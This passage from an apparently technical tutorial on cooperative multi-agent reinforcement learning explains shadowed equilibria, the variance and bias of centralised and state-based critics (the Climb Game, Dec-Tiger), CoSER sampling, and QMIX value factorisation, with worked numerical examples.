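$$\frac{11-30+0}{3}=-\frac{19}{3},\qquad \frac{-30+7+0}{3}=-\frac{23}{3},\qquad \frac{0+6+5}{3}=\frac{11}{3}.$$

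The third action looks best by a wide margin. It also looks best to agent 2, whose values are $-19/3$, $-17/3$ and $5/3$.

A centralised critic stores the whole payoff table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries its first action, the update uses the 11 only if agent 2 also chooses its first action, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it uses −30 or 0, so the average is again $-19/3$. With either critic, the expected gradient with respect to agent 1's scores is −0.96 for the first action, −1.41 for the second and +2.37 for the third.

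Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times. With both kinds of critic, the agents settled on their third actions, for a payoff of 5, while a central controller that chose both actions always reached 11. A pair of third actions is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise the payoff to 6 by switching to its second action, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. The runs probably stalled at 5 because agents that have become nearly certain of one action rarely try another. Even if the agents had reached 7, they would have been stuck there, since the payoff falls to −30 if only one of them switches to its first action.

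This trap is called a shadowed equilibrium. Agents settle on a poor joint choice because the best one looks bad unless their teammates already play their part. In the Climb Game, agent 1 does best with its first action only if agent 2 chooses its own first action more than about 65% of the time, assuming agent 2 splits the rest evenly between its other actions. Agent 2 faces a similar threshold, so each agent has to wait for the other.

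The same thing happens in tasks with more than one step. In Move Box, two agents must carry a box together to one of two destinations. The nearer one gives a reward of 10 and the farther one 100, but neither agent can reach the farther one alone. Lyu and colleagues found that teams with either kind of history-based critic settled on the nearer destination.

Game theorists describe such cases as a conflict between payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer when the other player's choice is uncertain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses these terms to explain why independent learners often end up with the worse outcome. Its example is a two-action game with a payoff of $K$ if both agents choose the better action, 0 if both choose the other, and $-P$ if they differ. That game has a bad equilibrium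 but lacks the conflict, because against a teammate who chooses at random, the better action's expected payoff is $K/2$ higher than the other's, however large the penalty. The agents reach the bad equilibrium only if they start out favouring the worse action, whereas in the Climb Game they reach it from completely random play.

Escaping a shadowed equilibrium therefore requires a different objective rather than a more accurate critic. One option is optimism, which gives good outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. In the extreme case, an agent judges each action by its best possible result. Agent 1's three actions are then worth 11, 7 and 6, so it chooses the first. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a milder version on a grid where two agents can either stay at a safe location or move to a better one that is riskier if the other agent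 strays. Even with exactly computed values, ordinary learners mostly stayed at the safe location, and optimistic updates helped them reach the better one. Optimism can also mislead an agent, because a high payoff may be due to luck rather than to a teammate's cooperation.

### More variance with the centralised critic

The second theorem contradicts the claim that centralised critics reduce variance. Since both gradient estimates have the same average, their variances differ only by their mean squares. The factor $\nabla\log\pi_i$ is the same in both and is fixed once $h_i$ and $a_i$ are given. What remains is the average of $Q^2$ minus the square of the average of $Q$, which is the variance of $Q$ given what agent $i$ knows:

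$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{centralised}}]-\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{decentralised}}]=\mathbb{E}_{h_i,a_i}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\left(Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,|\,h_i,a_i\right)\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i\|^2\Big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the single-sample gradient estimate. The difference is zero only if the teammates' histories and actions never change the value of an action that agent $i$ can learn from; otherwise, the centralised critic gives a noisier estimate.

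Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a game about making breakfast. Agent 1 chooses pickles or cereal, and agent 2 chooses vodka or milk. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other two combinations give 0. If both agents choose at random, a decentralised critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5 whatever agent 2 chooses. A centralised critic assigns it 3 when agent 2 chooses milk and 0 when agent 2 chooses vodka. These values also average 1.5, but their variance is 2.25, compared with 0 for the decentralised critic.

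The centralised values are more precise, but they are also noisier for agent 1. It must choose its food without knowing the drink, so the extra precision is just random variation to it.

COMA's baseline removes some of it. With milk, agent 1's baseline is $(3+0)/2=1.5$, so cereal gets an advantage of $3-1.5=1.5$. With vodka, the baseline is $(0+1)/2=0.5$ and the advantage is $-0.5$. The variance for cereal falls from 2.25 to 1. For pickles it rises, from 0.25 to 1, but the gradient as a whole becomes less noisy. The table gives the average and variance of the push on agent 1's score for cereal:

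| What multiplies the gradient | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised value | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Decentralised value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Centralised value minus the overall average of 1 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Decentralised value minus the overall average of 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| COMA's counterfactual advantage | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The centralised critic adds 0.3125 to the variance with or without the ordinary baseline of 1, as the formula predicts. COMA has lower variance than a centralised critic with the ordinary baseline, but higher variance than a decentralised critic with that baseline. COMA cannot remove the remaining noise because the value of cereal depends on the drink.

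The theorem concerns the value that multiplies the gradient. Extra information in the baseline can have the opposite effect, as *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) finds for teams with unfamiliar members.

### Noise from what teammates see

In the breakfast game, all the extra noise comes from a teammate's choice of action. Lyu and colleagues call this noise multi-action variance. Teammates' observations can also add noise, which they call multi-observation variance. Their example is a guessing game in which each of two agents sees a random bit and must guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise.

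Neither agent has any information about the other's bit, so no pair of decentralised policies can average more than 0. If both agents guess at random, a decentralised critic values every guess at 0. A centralised critic takes both bits and both guesses as input, so its value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. This value has a variance of 50, but the variation gives the agents nothing useful to learn. COMA's baseline would halve the variance to 25 by cancelling the effect of the teammate's guess, but an agent's own guess would still earn credit or blame depending on a bit that the agent never saw.

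Lyu and colleagues added a safe action that gives a reward of 5 if both agents take it. Agents learned to choose it reliably with decentralised critics but less consistently with a centralised one. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 made the centralised runs worse, and larger batches of experience helped, as one would expect if noise were the cause. Optimism is also risky in this game, because an agent that judged actions by their best result would keep guessing to get the 10 and ignore the safe 5.

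### How the noise grows with the team

Suppose each marine in a team fires or holds with equal probability, and each shot adds 1 to the return. For any one marine, firing is worth 1 more than holding, however large the team. With a centralised critic, the value used to update that marine's policy also varies with its teammates' shots. Each teammate adds a variance of 1/4, so the variance from teammates is 1 in a team of five and 6.5 in a team of 27. A decentralised critic doesn't add this variance.

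The bound that Kuba and colleagues derived for the extra variance likewise has one term for each teammate:

$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ and $B_i$ have the same meaning as in the bound for COMA. A teammate whose actions hardly affect the return adds almost nothing. Kuba and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state, so their bound covers noise from teammates' actions but leaves out noise from their observations.

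In the marine example, COMA's baseline would cancel all the teammates' noise, because the values of the shots add up. In general, one could remove the noise from teammates' actions by averaging the centralised critic over all their possible joint actions, since their policies are available during training. But that average has $|\mathbb{A}|^{n-1}$ terms, which is 14,641 for five marines with eleven actions each.

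### When the critics have to be learned

Training with either kind of critic requires averaging over what the teammates see and do. A decentralised critic does this while it learns its values, so the actor's updates use values that are already averaged. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens across the actor's updates instead. The theorems assume exact critics, so they count only the noise in the actor's updates and leave out any noise from learning the critic.

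In practice critics must be learned, and a centralised critic is easier to learn. In the breakfast game, it needs only one or two samples of each combination, since cereal with milk always gives a reward of 3. For a decentralised critic, the reward for cereal is 3 on some days and 0 on others, so it needs many samples to arrive at the average of 1.5. If agent 2 then starts to choose milk more often, the correct value rises and the decentralised critic's estimate lags behind, while the centralised values stay correct. In longer tasks the centralised values change too, because they depend on what all the agents do later, but Lyu and colleagues still expect them to be easier to keep up to date. They conclude that the choice is a trade-off, because decentralised critics give steadier but more biased updates than centralised ones.

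Adding agents makes both sides of the trade-off worse. The centralised critic takes a larger input and passes on more noise, while the decentralised critic learns from returns that vary more, even though its input stays the same size.

In most of the experiments, the two sides roughly cancelled out. Lyu and colleagues tuned both methods by grid search and usually ran each 20 times per task. The results were nearly identical in predator-and-prey, box pushing, several grid worlds and three easy SMAC battles. They left out the harder battles because neither method could cope with them in its plain form. Foerster and colleagues had found a clear advantage for centralised critics in StarCraft, but those critics also saw the game state, so the result does not isolate the effect of pooling the agents' histories.

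Where the methods differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In several navigation tasks, agents have to reach their targets without colliding. These tasks have no bad equilibrium, and the obvious move is right at almost every step. Yet some runs with a centralised critic struggled to find the best solution, while decentralised runs found it reliably.

Cleaner is a maze in which two agents get a reward of 1 for every cell they are the first to enter. The maze has two separate paths, so the agents should split up. With a centralised critic, both learned to take the longer path. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates. Splitting up earns more reward only if each agent consistently follows its own path, and agents whose policies keep shifting do better by both going where there is most to clean.

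Capture Target was meant to test the effect of teammates' observations directly. Two agents chase a moving target around a grid and are rewarded only if they reach it simultaneously. Each agent always sees its own position but sees the target unreliably. When Lyu and colleagues enlarged the grid from 6×6 to 12×12, the centralised critic fell behind the decentralised one. They argued in 2021 that a larger grid increases multi-observation variance "and nothing else", but left those last three words out of the journal version. A larger grid also makes the target harder to catch and gives the centralised critic many more combinations of positions to learn. The drop is evidence that centralised critics scale poorly in this task, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to noise in the gradient.

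### Choosing joint actions more evenly

Some researchers have recently tried to reduce the noise by changing how agents collect data. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, start from a game that should be easy to learn. If both agents choose A, each gets 12. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a random partner, A is worth 6 on average and B 4, so the expected gradient points towards the best outcome.

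Now suppose the agents play four rounds before they update their policies. Agent 1 happens to choose A, B, A, B while agent 2 chooses B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions equally often, but A has always earned 0 and B has always earned 6, so both shift towards B. Such accidents are common in small batches. With random play, the agents never choose A together in about 32% of four-round batches. If an unlucky batch moves both agents far enough towards B, the expected gradient also starts to point towards B.

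More data would solve the problem slowly. Corrado and Hanna's method, CoSER, instead uses a central policy to choose the joint actions during training. This policy starts out identical to the agents' combined policies. A neural network then raises the probability of any joint action that has come up less often than it should, within a limit that prevents drastic changes. The agents' policies learn from the resulting data in the usual way, and only they are used after training. In theory, if the central policy always picks the most under-sampled joint action, the mismatch between the data and the intended distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$ after $m$ visits to a state, compared with $1/m$ for ordinary sampling.

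The coordination is essential because, if each agent corrected only its own record, one could alternate between A and B while the other alternated in the opposite order, and they would never choose A together. Corrado and Hanna tested such an uncoordinated version, which lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points in a small grid world. CoSER raised it by 15 points there, by 19 in a task where two agents must push a boulder together, and by 10 in a foraging task. These are averages over 100 runs with multi-agent PPO.

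The central policy needs a probability for every joint action, so the method is hard to extend to large teams. The method also helps little when agents rarely return to similar states within a batch, because it then cannot correct an imbalance. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses a centralised critic in competitive card games to average over players' later actions, without central sampling.

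None of this removes a shadowed equilibrium. Corrado and Hanna changed the rewards in some of their games so that the expected gradient pointed towards the best outcome from the start. With the original payoffs of the Climb Game, perfectly even sampling would only bring agent 1's estimate of the value of its first action closer to $-19/3$.

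## Dec-Tiger: when the critic sees a state the agents cannot

The critics in the Climb Game and the breakfast game used histories and actions. Many centralised critics use the environment's true state instead, because a simulator supplies it without extra effort. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this habit to COMA and MADDPG, which both performed well with such critics. Many later methods copied the design without examining it.

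The state is an attractive input for a critic because it has a fixed length and contains in a few numbers what a history may show only after many observations. A critic that takes histories usually needs a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember before it can predict returns well. But the agents must act on their histories, and a critic that evaluates states can misjudge the value of those histories.

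### Two agents, two doors and a tiger

Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem from 2003, shows how. Two agents face two doors. A tiger sits behind one of them, with equal probability, and stays there. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, the team pays 2, and each agent separately hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the episode:

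| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The state is a single bit, left or right. The number of possible joint histories quadruples with every listen, reaching 16 after two and more than a million after ten.

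Lyu and colleagues analyse a simple policy without discounting. Each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, or picks one at random if it has heard the tiger once on each side. An agent chooses the safe door with probability $0.85^2+0.85\times0.15=0.85$, so the opening is worth on average

$$0.85^2\times20+0.15^2\times(-50)+2\times0.85\times0.15\times(-100)=-12.175.$$

The two listens cost another 4, which makes the true value at the start −16.175.

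This is not a good policy. The second listen leaves each agent's accuracy at 0.85, and a team that always opened the left door immediately would average −15. Listening helps if the agents make better use of what they hear. If each agent opens a door only after hearing the tiger twice on the same side, and otherwise listens again, the team averages about 5.19 over three steps.

### What the state value leaves out

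A state-based critic's values for opening a door are correct. Opening a door ends the episode, so the value is the reward, and averaging that reward over the tiger's possible positions gives the correct history value.

The trouble is with listening. To value a listen, the critic has to predict what the team will do next, which depends on how often the agents have already listened. The state does not contain that number. With the tiger on the left, the team acts three times per episode, and two of those actions are listens. The state value therefore treats the next action as a listen with probability 2/3 and an opening with probability 1/3:

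$$Q=-2+\tfrac{2}{3}Q+\tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175),\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=-18.175.$$

The value is the same with the tiger on the right. It would be correct for a team that forgot after every listen how often it had listened, and so paid for three listens on average instead of two. The exact figure depends on the training method. A critic trained on complete returns, rather than on its own next-step estimates, would average the true values of the first and second listens, −16.175 and −14.175, and arrive at −15.175. In either case, one number has to serve for every history:

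| What the agents have heard before both listen | True value of listening | State value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| One sound each, from the same side | −1.00 | −18.175 |
| One sound each, from different sides | −52.67 | −18.175 |
| Two sounds each, all from the left | 17.93 | −18.175 |

An agent that has heard one sound doesn't know whether its teammate heard the same one. Given what it knows, listening a second time is worth −14.175, which is 4 more than the state value.

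In the last row, the policy would not listen again, but the value of doing so is well defined. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.999, and the agents will open the right door next whatever they hear. Lyu and colleagues give this extra listen a value of 19.93, but their appendix gives the same value for opening the right door immediately. Listening has a reward of −2, so the value of listening first must be 17.93.

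Most implementations use the one-step estimate of the advantage, $r+V(s')-V(s)$. Listening does not move the tiger, so $s'=s$ and the estimate for a listen is always −2, whatever the agents have heard and whatever policy they follow. The estimate therefore never reflects that listening makes a later opening safer. Agents may still learn to listen, because the team does worse, averaging −57.5, if each agent opens a door at random. The values for opening still depend on where the tiger is, so Lyu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the state-based critic gives no information about how to change the policy.

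### The bias theorems

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved for a single agent that state values can be biased, and the 2022 article by Lyu and colleagues extended the result to teams. The proof needs two histories that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state but lead to different behaviour. In Dec-Tiger, one is the empty history. In the other, each agent has heard the tiger once on each side. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door in both cases. However, the team listens after the empty history, for an expected return of −16.175, and opens doors at random after the other, for −57.5. Averaging $V(s)$ over the two positions gives the same number both times, so the equation

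$$V(\mathbf{h})=\mathbb{E}_{s|\mathbf{h}}\left[V(s)\right]$$

must fail for at least one of the histories.

Lyu and colleagues show that errors in the values do not always cancel in the gradient. Their counterexample is a policy with a separate parameter for every history and action. Each parameter's gradient depends on the average value of its own history and action, so no other error can offset an error in that average.

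Baisero and Amato also found that $V(s)$ may not be well defined. With the tiger on the left, the team listens with probability 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third. Without a time index, the probability of listening in this state has no single value, and a critic's target can keep changing with the latest batch of data. Lyu and colleagues resolve this in their journal article by weighting each time step by its discount, which gives the 2/3 in the calculation above. The bias remains after this fix, and it also appears in fixed-length tasks, where defining $V(s)$ is not a problem.

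Even an unbiased state-based critic adds noise. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a barista who doesn't know which drink a customer wants earns 1 for serving it and −1 for serving the other. Serving tea has a history value of 0, but its state value is 1 or −1 depending on the customer's preference, so the state value has a variance of 1. The barista can't use that variation to choose a drink. An exact state-based critic never beats an exact history-based one on both bias and variance.

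These results undermine COMA's convergence proof. Foerster and colleagues had argued that the product of the agents' policies is a single joint policy, so the known proof for single-agent actor-critic methods applies. Lyu and colleagues object that this holds only in fully observable environments. The policy gradient requires the value of an action given the information on which the policy acts. For a team with partial observations, that information is the joint history, but $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ conditions on the state instead. The bias comes from this $Q$ and not from the counterfactual baseline that COMA subtracts from it, since the baseline still does not depend on the agent's own action.

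### A critic with both history and state

The remedy is to give the critic both inputs. In $Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})$, the history determines how the agents will behave and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaging over the states that fit the history gives the correct value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s|\mathbf{h}}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\right]=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}).$$

This average holds the history fixed, whereas a state value also averages over other histories that could have led to the same state. The expected gradient equals that of a history-based critic, by the same averaging argument as for decentralised critics.

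The cost is variance. For exact critics, Lyu and colleagues prove the ordering

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{history and state}}]\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{joint history}}]\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{own history}}],$$

where the last inequality is the earlier result that a centralised critic adds noise. All three gradients have the same average.

Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice and opens the right door. The three critics then give the following values, averaged over everything agent 1 does not know:

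| Critic's input | Possible values | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own history and action | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Joint history and joint action | 19.93, 17.89, −100 | −0.85 | 2,030 |
| Joint history, state and joint action | 20, −50, −100 | −0.85 | 2,052 |

Almost all of the noise comes from the teammate, who opens the other door 17% of the time. The tiger's position adds only about 1%, because agent 1 is 97% sure of it. It adds far more when the agents are unsure where the tiger is. If each has heard one sound from each side, opening the left door together is worth −15 on average, but a critic with access to the state gives either 20 or −50, a variance of 1,225. Baisero and Amato expect the extra variance to shrink during training, because good policies in such tasks reduce the agents' uncertainty before they act.

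Lyu and colleagues found that agents trained on Dec-Tiger with a centralised history-based critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. Agents with decentralised critics did better. The researchers attribute the difference to noise, because a team can reliably earn the reward of 20 only if both policies are stable enough to coordinate.

### Why the noisiest critic often learns best

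The ordering assumes exact critics. When critics have to be learned, the trade-off between centralised and decentralised critics also applies to critics that see the state. Lyu and colleagues observe that the noisiest critics tend to be the easiest to learn. A critic that sees the tiger's position needs only a few examples to learn the value of opening the left door together, because the reward is always the same for a given position. A critic that sees only histories receives a reward of 20 in some episodes and −50 in others for the same joint action, and has to learn the right average for each history.

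Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, express the advantage as an inequality. Let $G$ be the return and $i$ any extra signal that depends on the state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i|h}\left[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,h,i)\right]\le\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,h).$$

The extra signal makes the returns the critic learns from less variable on average. The value function may still be no easier to approximate, because it also has more inputs.

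Baisero and Amato offer a different explanation. They conjecture that the state acts as a ready-made feature of the history, a rough substitute for the probabilities that an ideal memory would compute. They argue that it cannot make the values "more informative", since the policy gradient requires only the history value. They also conjecture that any state drawn from those probabilities would do as well as the true one. Such a state would leave the expected gradient unchanged if the critic were already exact. But given the history, it would be unrelated to the return that actually followed, so it could not reduce the noise in the critic's training targets, whereas the true state can.

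A third account concerns imperfect memory. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, consider a single agent whose policy uses a fixed summary $z$ of its history. Suppose a listener in the tiger problem remembers only the last sound, which came from the left. Its summary implies that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. The full history might imply 0.97, if the previous sound also came from the left, or 0.5, if it came from the right. The summary does not distinguish between these histories, a problem called aliasing.

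Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error of a critic that sees only $z$ and of one that sees $z$ and $s$. Both bounds include a sampling error that shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ after $K$ updates, an error from the critic's limited features, and an error from a mismatch between the states it samples and those from which it takes its next estimates. The critic without the state has a further term:

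$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\Big|\,z_0\right]\right\|.$$

Here $b$ is the distribution over states given the full history, $\hat b$ is the distribution given only the summary, and the inner norm measures the distance between them. The critic updates its estimates over $m$ steps at a time, and the outer norm averages over starting summaries. More data does not reduce this term, because the summary alone is not enough to predict future summaries, and a critic that learns from its own later estimates therefore settles on wrong values. The state and summary together are enough, so the term disappears when the critic sees both.

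However, the actor still has only the summary, and fitting its update to advantages that vary with the state can leave a larger residual error. The comparison is also between upper bounds, and it assumes linear critics and a fixed memory. If the summary kept everything relevant in the history, the aliasing term would be zero for both critics.

The experiments mostly favour giving the critic both history and state. Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight single-agent navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In Heaven-Hell, an agent reaches a fork where one branch leads to a reward and the other to a penalty. It can find out which is which only by visiting a priest elsewhere before choosing. The state-based critic gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had made the visit. Only agents trained with the history-and-state critic learned to solve the task. Across the eight tasks,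 this critic matched or beat the other two, while the state-based critic was competitive in only one.

In teams, the gains were smaller. Lyu and colleagues found similar results for all the critics in most environments, but the history-and-state critic did better in several of the more complicated or less observable ones. In predator-and-prey, it began to outperform the others late in training. Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-and-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task.

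### Why state-based critics did well on SMAC

State-based critics can be unbiased under partial observability if each agent acts only on its latest observation and the state determines that observation. The state then contains everything needed to predict the agents' behaviour. Acting without memory is not enough by itself. In Dec-Tiger, the same state can produce either sound, so a state value averages over sounds that the agents did not hear.

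SMAC comes close to meeting both conditions. The positions and health of the units determine what each marine observes, and events outside its field of view rarely change what it should do. The agents also have less to find out because SMAC's starting positions are fixed, though SMACv2 later randomised them. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics, and the state-based version performed best in most of the SMAC scenarios they tested. A history-based critic had to learn to ignore a long record that added little to the current state. MADDPG's particle tasks are also nearly free of the problem, because the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. State-based critics therefore became popular through benchmarks that were unlikely to reveal their bias.

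The bias can occasionally help. In the box-carrying task Move Box, agents trained with the state-based critic reached the more rewarding destination, which teams with history-based critics missed. The bias may therefore help agents escape a shadowed equilibrium, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to do so reliably. In a recycling task where large items need two agents, the agents ended up collecting small items individually with every critic that Lyu and colleagues tried.

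### Choosing what to add to the history

The critic can use a signal that depends on the state instead of the entire state. Ebi and colleagues prove that any such signal leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that the critic also receives the history. The proof is the same averaging step as before, with the signal in place of the state. Their theory covers one agent, but to that agent, its teammates' histories are part of the hidden state, so a centralised history-based critic fits the same pattern.

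The signal could even be the action recommended by an expert who sees the true state. In the tiger problem, this expert would always recommend opening the safe door. An agent trained to imitate the expert would never learn to listen, because the expert never needs to. A critic can use the recommendation to predict returns without training the actor to copy it.

Since every such signal is unbiased, the designer can choose among them by how much they help the critic. Ebi and colleagues propose a test of statistical dependence to run before training and a second test to measure afterwards how much a signal improved the prediction of returns. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar finding for multi-agent PPO, which can perform best when designers hand-pick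 the relevant features of state and history, so the critic does not have to learn which ones to ignore.

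## QMIX: building a team value from individual values

A centralised critic helps to train a policy and is not used after training. Factored-value methods have no separate policy, so each agent acts on its own part of the team's value function. When every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the result must therefore be the joint action with the highest team value.

### Individual-global-max

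Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, called this condition individual-global-max. If $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ is the team value and $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ is agent $i$'s individual value, it reads

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

QMIX's monotonicity condition makes decentralised execution possible and reduces the computation needed for training. Each Q-learning update uses the highest team value at the next step. With five marines and eleven actions each, QMIX can find that value by comparing 55 individual values instead of 161,051 joint ones. This search depends only on how each agent's values rank its actions, so $Q_i$ need not predict any return.

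The simplest function that meets the condition is a sum, $Q_{tot}=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as VDN to avoid "lazy agents", which stop learning to contribute because their exploration would disrupt something useful a teammate has already learned.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that a sum is stricter than necessary. It is enough that the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

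$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

If the agents switch one at a time from any joint action to their individually best actions, each switch raises one $Q_i$ or leaves it unchanged, so $Q_{tot}$ never falls. The resulting joint action therefore maximises $Q_{tot}$.

### One training step

QMIX computes the team value with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose inputs are the individual values. Its weights are non-negative, so the team value never falls when an individual value rises. Other networks, called hypernetworks, generate these weights from the environment's true state, and taking the absolute value of their output keeps the weights non-negative. The mixing network's biases also depend on the state but may be negative. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, increasing any state variable could never lower the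 team value, which makes no sense for a variable such as a position on a map.

During training, each agent usually takes the action its own network values most, and sometimes takes a random one. The algorithm stores whole episodes and draws a batch of them for each update. For every step in the batch, each agent's network computes the value of the action the agent took, and the mixing network combines these values into $Q_{tot}$. The target is $r+\gamma\max Q_{tot}$, where an older copy of all the networks computes the maximum at the next step. The update reduces the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and this target.

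Suppose that in some state the mixing network amounts to $Q_{tot}=2Q_1+0.5Q_2+1$, and that the two agents' actions have individual values of 3 and 4. The team value is then 9. If the reward is 1 and the best team value at the next step is 10, the target is $1+0.99\times10=10.9$, so the estimate is 1.9 too low. The gradient passes back through the mixing weights, so the gradient for agent 1's value is four times as large as the one for agent 2's. QMIX assigns credit this way, without COMA's explicit comparison with other actions. In VDN, the two gradients would be equal.

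After training, the designers can discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks. Each marine keeps only the network that computes its own $Q_i$ and no longer needs the state.

In QMIX, the state can change how strongly an agent's individual value affects the team value, but it cannot make a higher individual value reduce the team value. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that has heard nothing must therefore rank the two doors in the same order wherever the tiger is, so QMIX cannot represent that the left door is better in one state and worse in the other.

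### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues used a small game to show what a sum of individual values cannot represent. Agent 1's opening move sends the team into one of two branches, where both agents then choose A or B. The first branch always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best plan is to enter the second branch and have both agents choose B.

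The least-squares additive fit to the rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8 adds the two agents' average rewards for their chosen actions and subtracts the overall mean of 2.5. Averaged over the other agent's actions, A yields 0.5 and B yields 4.5, so the fitted value of B with B is $4.5+4.5-2.5=6.5$. The team therefore prefers the branch that yields 7.

| Choices in the variable branch | Payoff | Best additive fit | VDN, learned | QMIX, learned |
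|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B and A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

QMIX can represent this table. If each agent gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, the mixing network needs a monotonic function that maps two zeros to 0, a zero and a one to 1, and two ones to 8, and such a function exists.

With a discount of 0.99, VDN valued the opening move towards the fixed branch at 6.94 and the move towards the variable branch at 6.35. QMIX valued them at 6.93 and 7.92. The agents acted entirely at random during training, so a lack of exploration cannot explain VDN's mistake. Inside the variable branch, VDN correctly ranks B with B first. It chooses the wrong opening move because it passes the 6.5 back to the previous step, where that value is compared with a correct 7.

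Rashid and colleagues also trained reduced versions of QMIX, which showed that the gain in this game comes from the nonlinear mixing. A version with nonlinear mixing but no state input learned a value of 8.02 for both agents choosing B, while two versions that used the state but kept a linear sum learned 6.58 and 6.40.

### What a monotonic mixture cannot represent

Monotonic mixing requires an agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its teammates do at that moment. If the 0 in the variable branch were a 2, agent 1 would do better with A when agent 2 chooses A, and with B when agent 2 chooses B. QMIX cannot represent these payoffs exactly. Its best fit replaces the 2 and both 1s with their average, about 1.33, but keeps the 8, so both agents still correctly choose B.

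The approximation does more harm when failed coordination is costly. Son and colleagues introduced a payoff table that has since become a standard test:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agents trained with QMIX choose a joint action with a reward of 0, although another joint action has a reward of 8. In experiments reported in *QPLEX* (2020), QMIX learned a value of −8.0 for the better joint action, and VDN learned −6.2.

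Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, blame the equal weight that the fit gives to every joint action. They argue that ranking A first would add more error in the other entries than it would remove from the best one, but this is false for this table. If both agents rank A last, the five entries in A's row and column must share a value, which is best set to their average of −8, and the squared error is 320. If both agents rank A first, the 8 fits exactly and the other eight entries share a value of −6, for an error of 288. The monotonic fit with the least error would therefore pick the 8. *Weighted QMIX* reports a fit with −12 in the five entries, which has an error of 400.

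The diagnosis does hold for slightly different payoffs. If the best payoff were 6 instead of 8, ranking A last would give an error of 259, while ranking it first would still give 288. For the original table, the trouble probably comes from how training reaches its fit. With a random teammate, A is worth −5.33 on average, and B and C are worth −4, so both agents begin by ranking A low. Exploration then makes this ranking harder to correct because the agents rarely try A together. If each agent acts at random in a tenth of its steps and otherwise avoids A, both choose A about once in 900 steps.

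### Why maximising can escape a trap that averaging cannot

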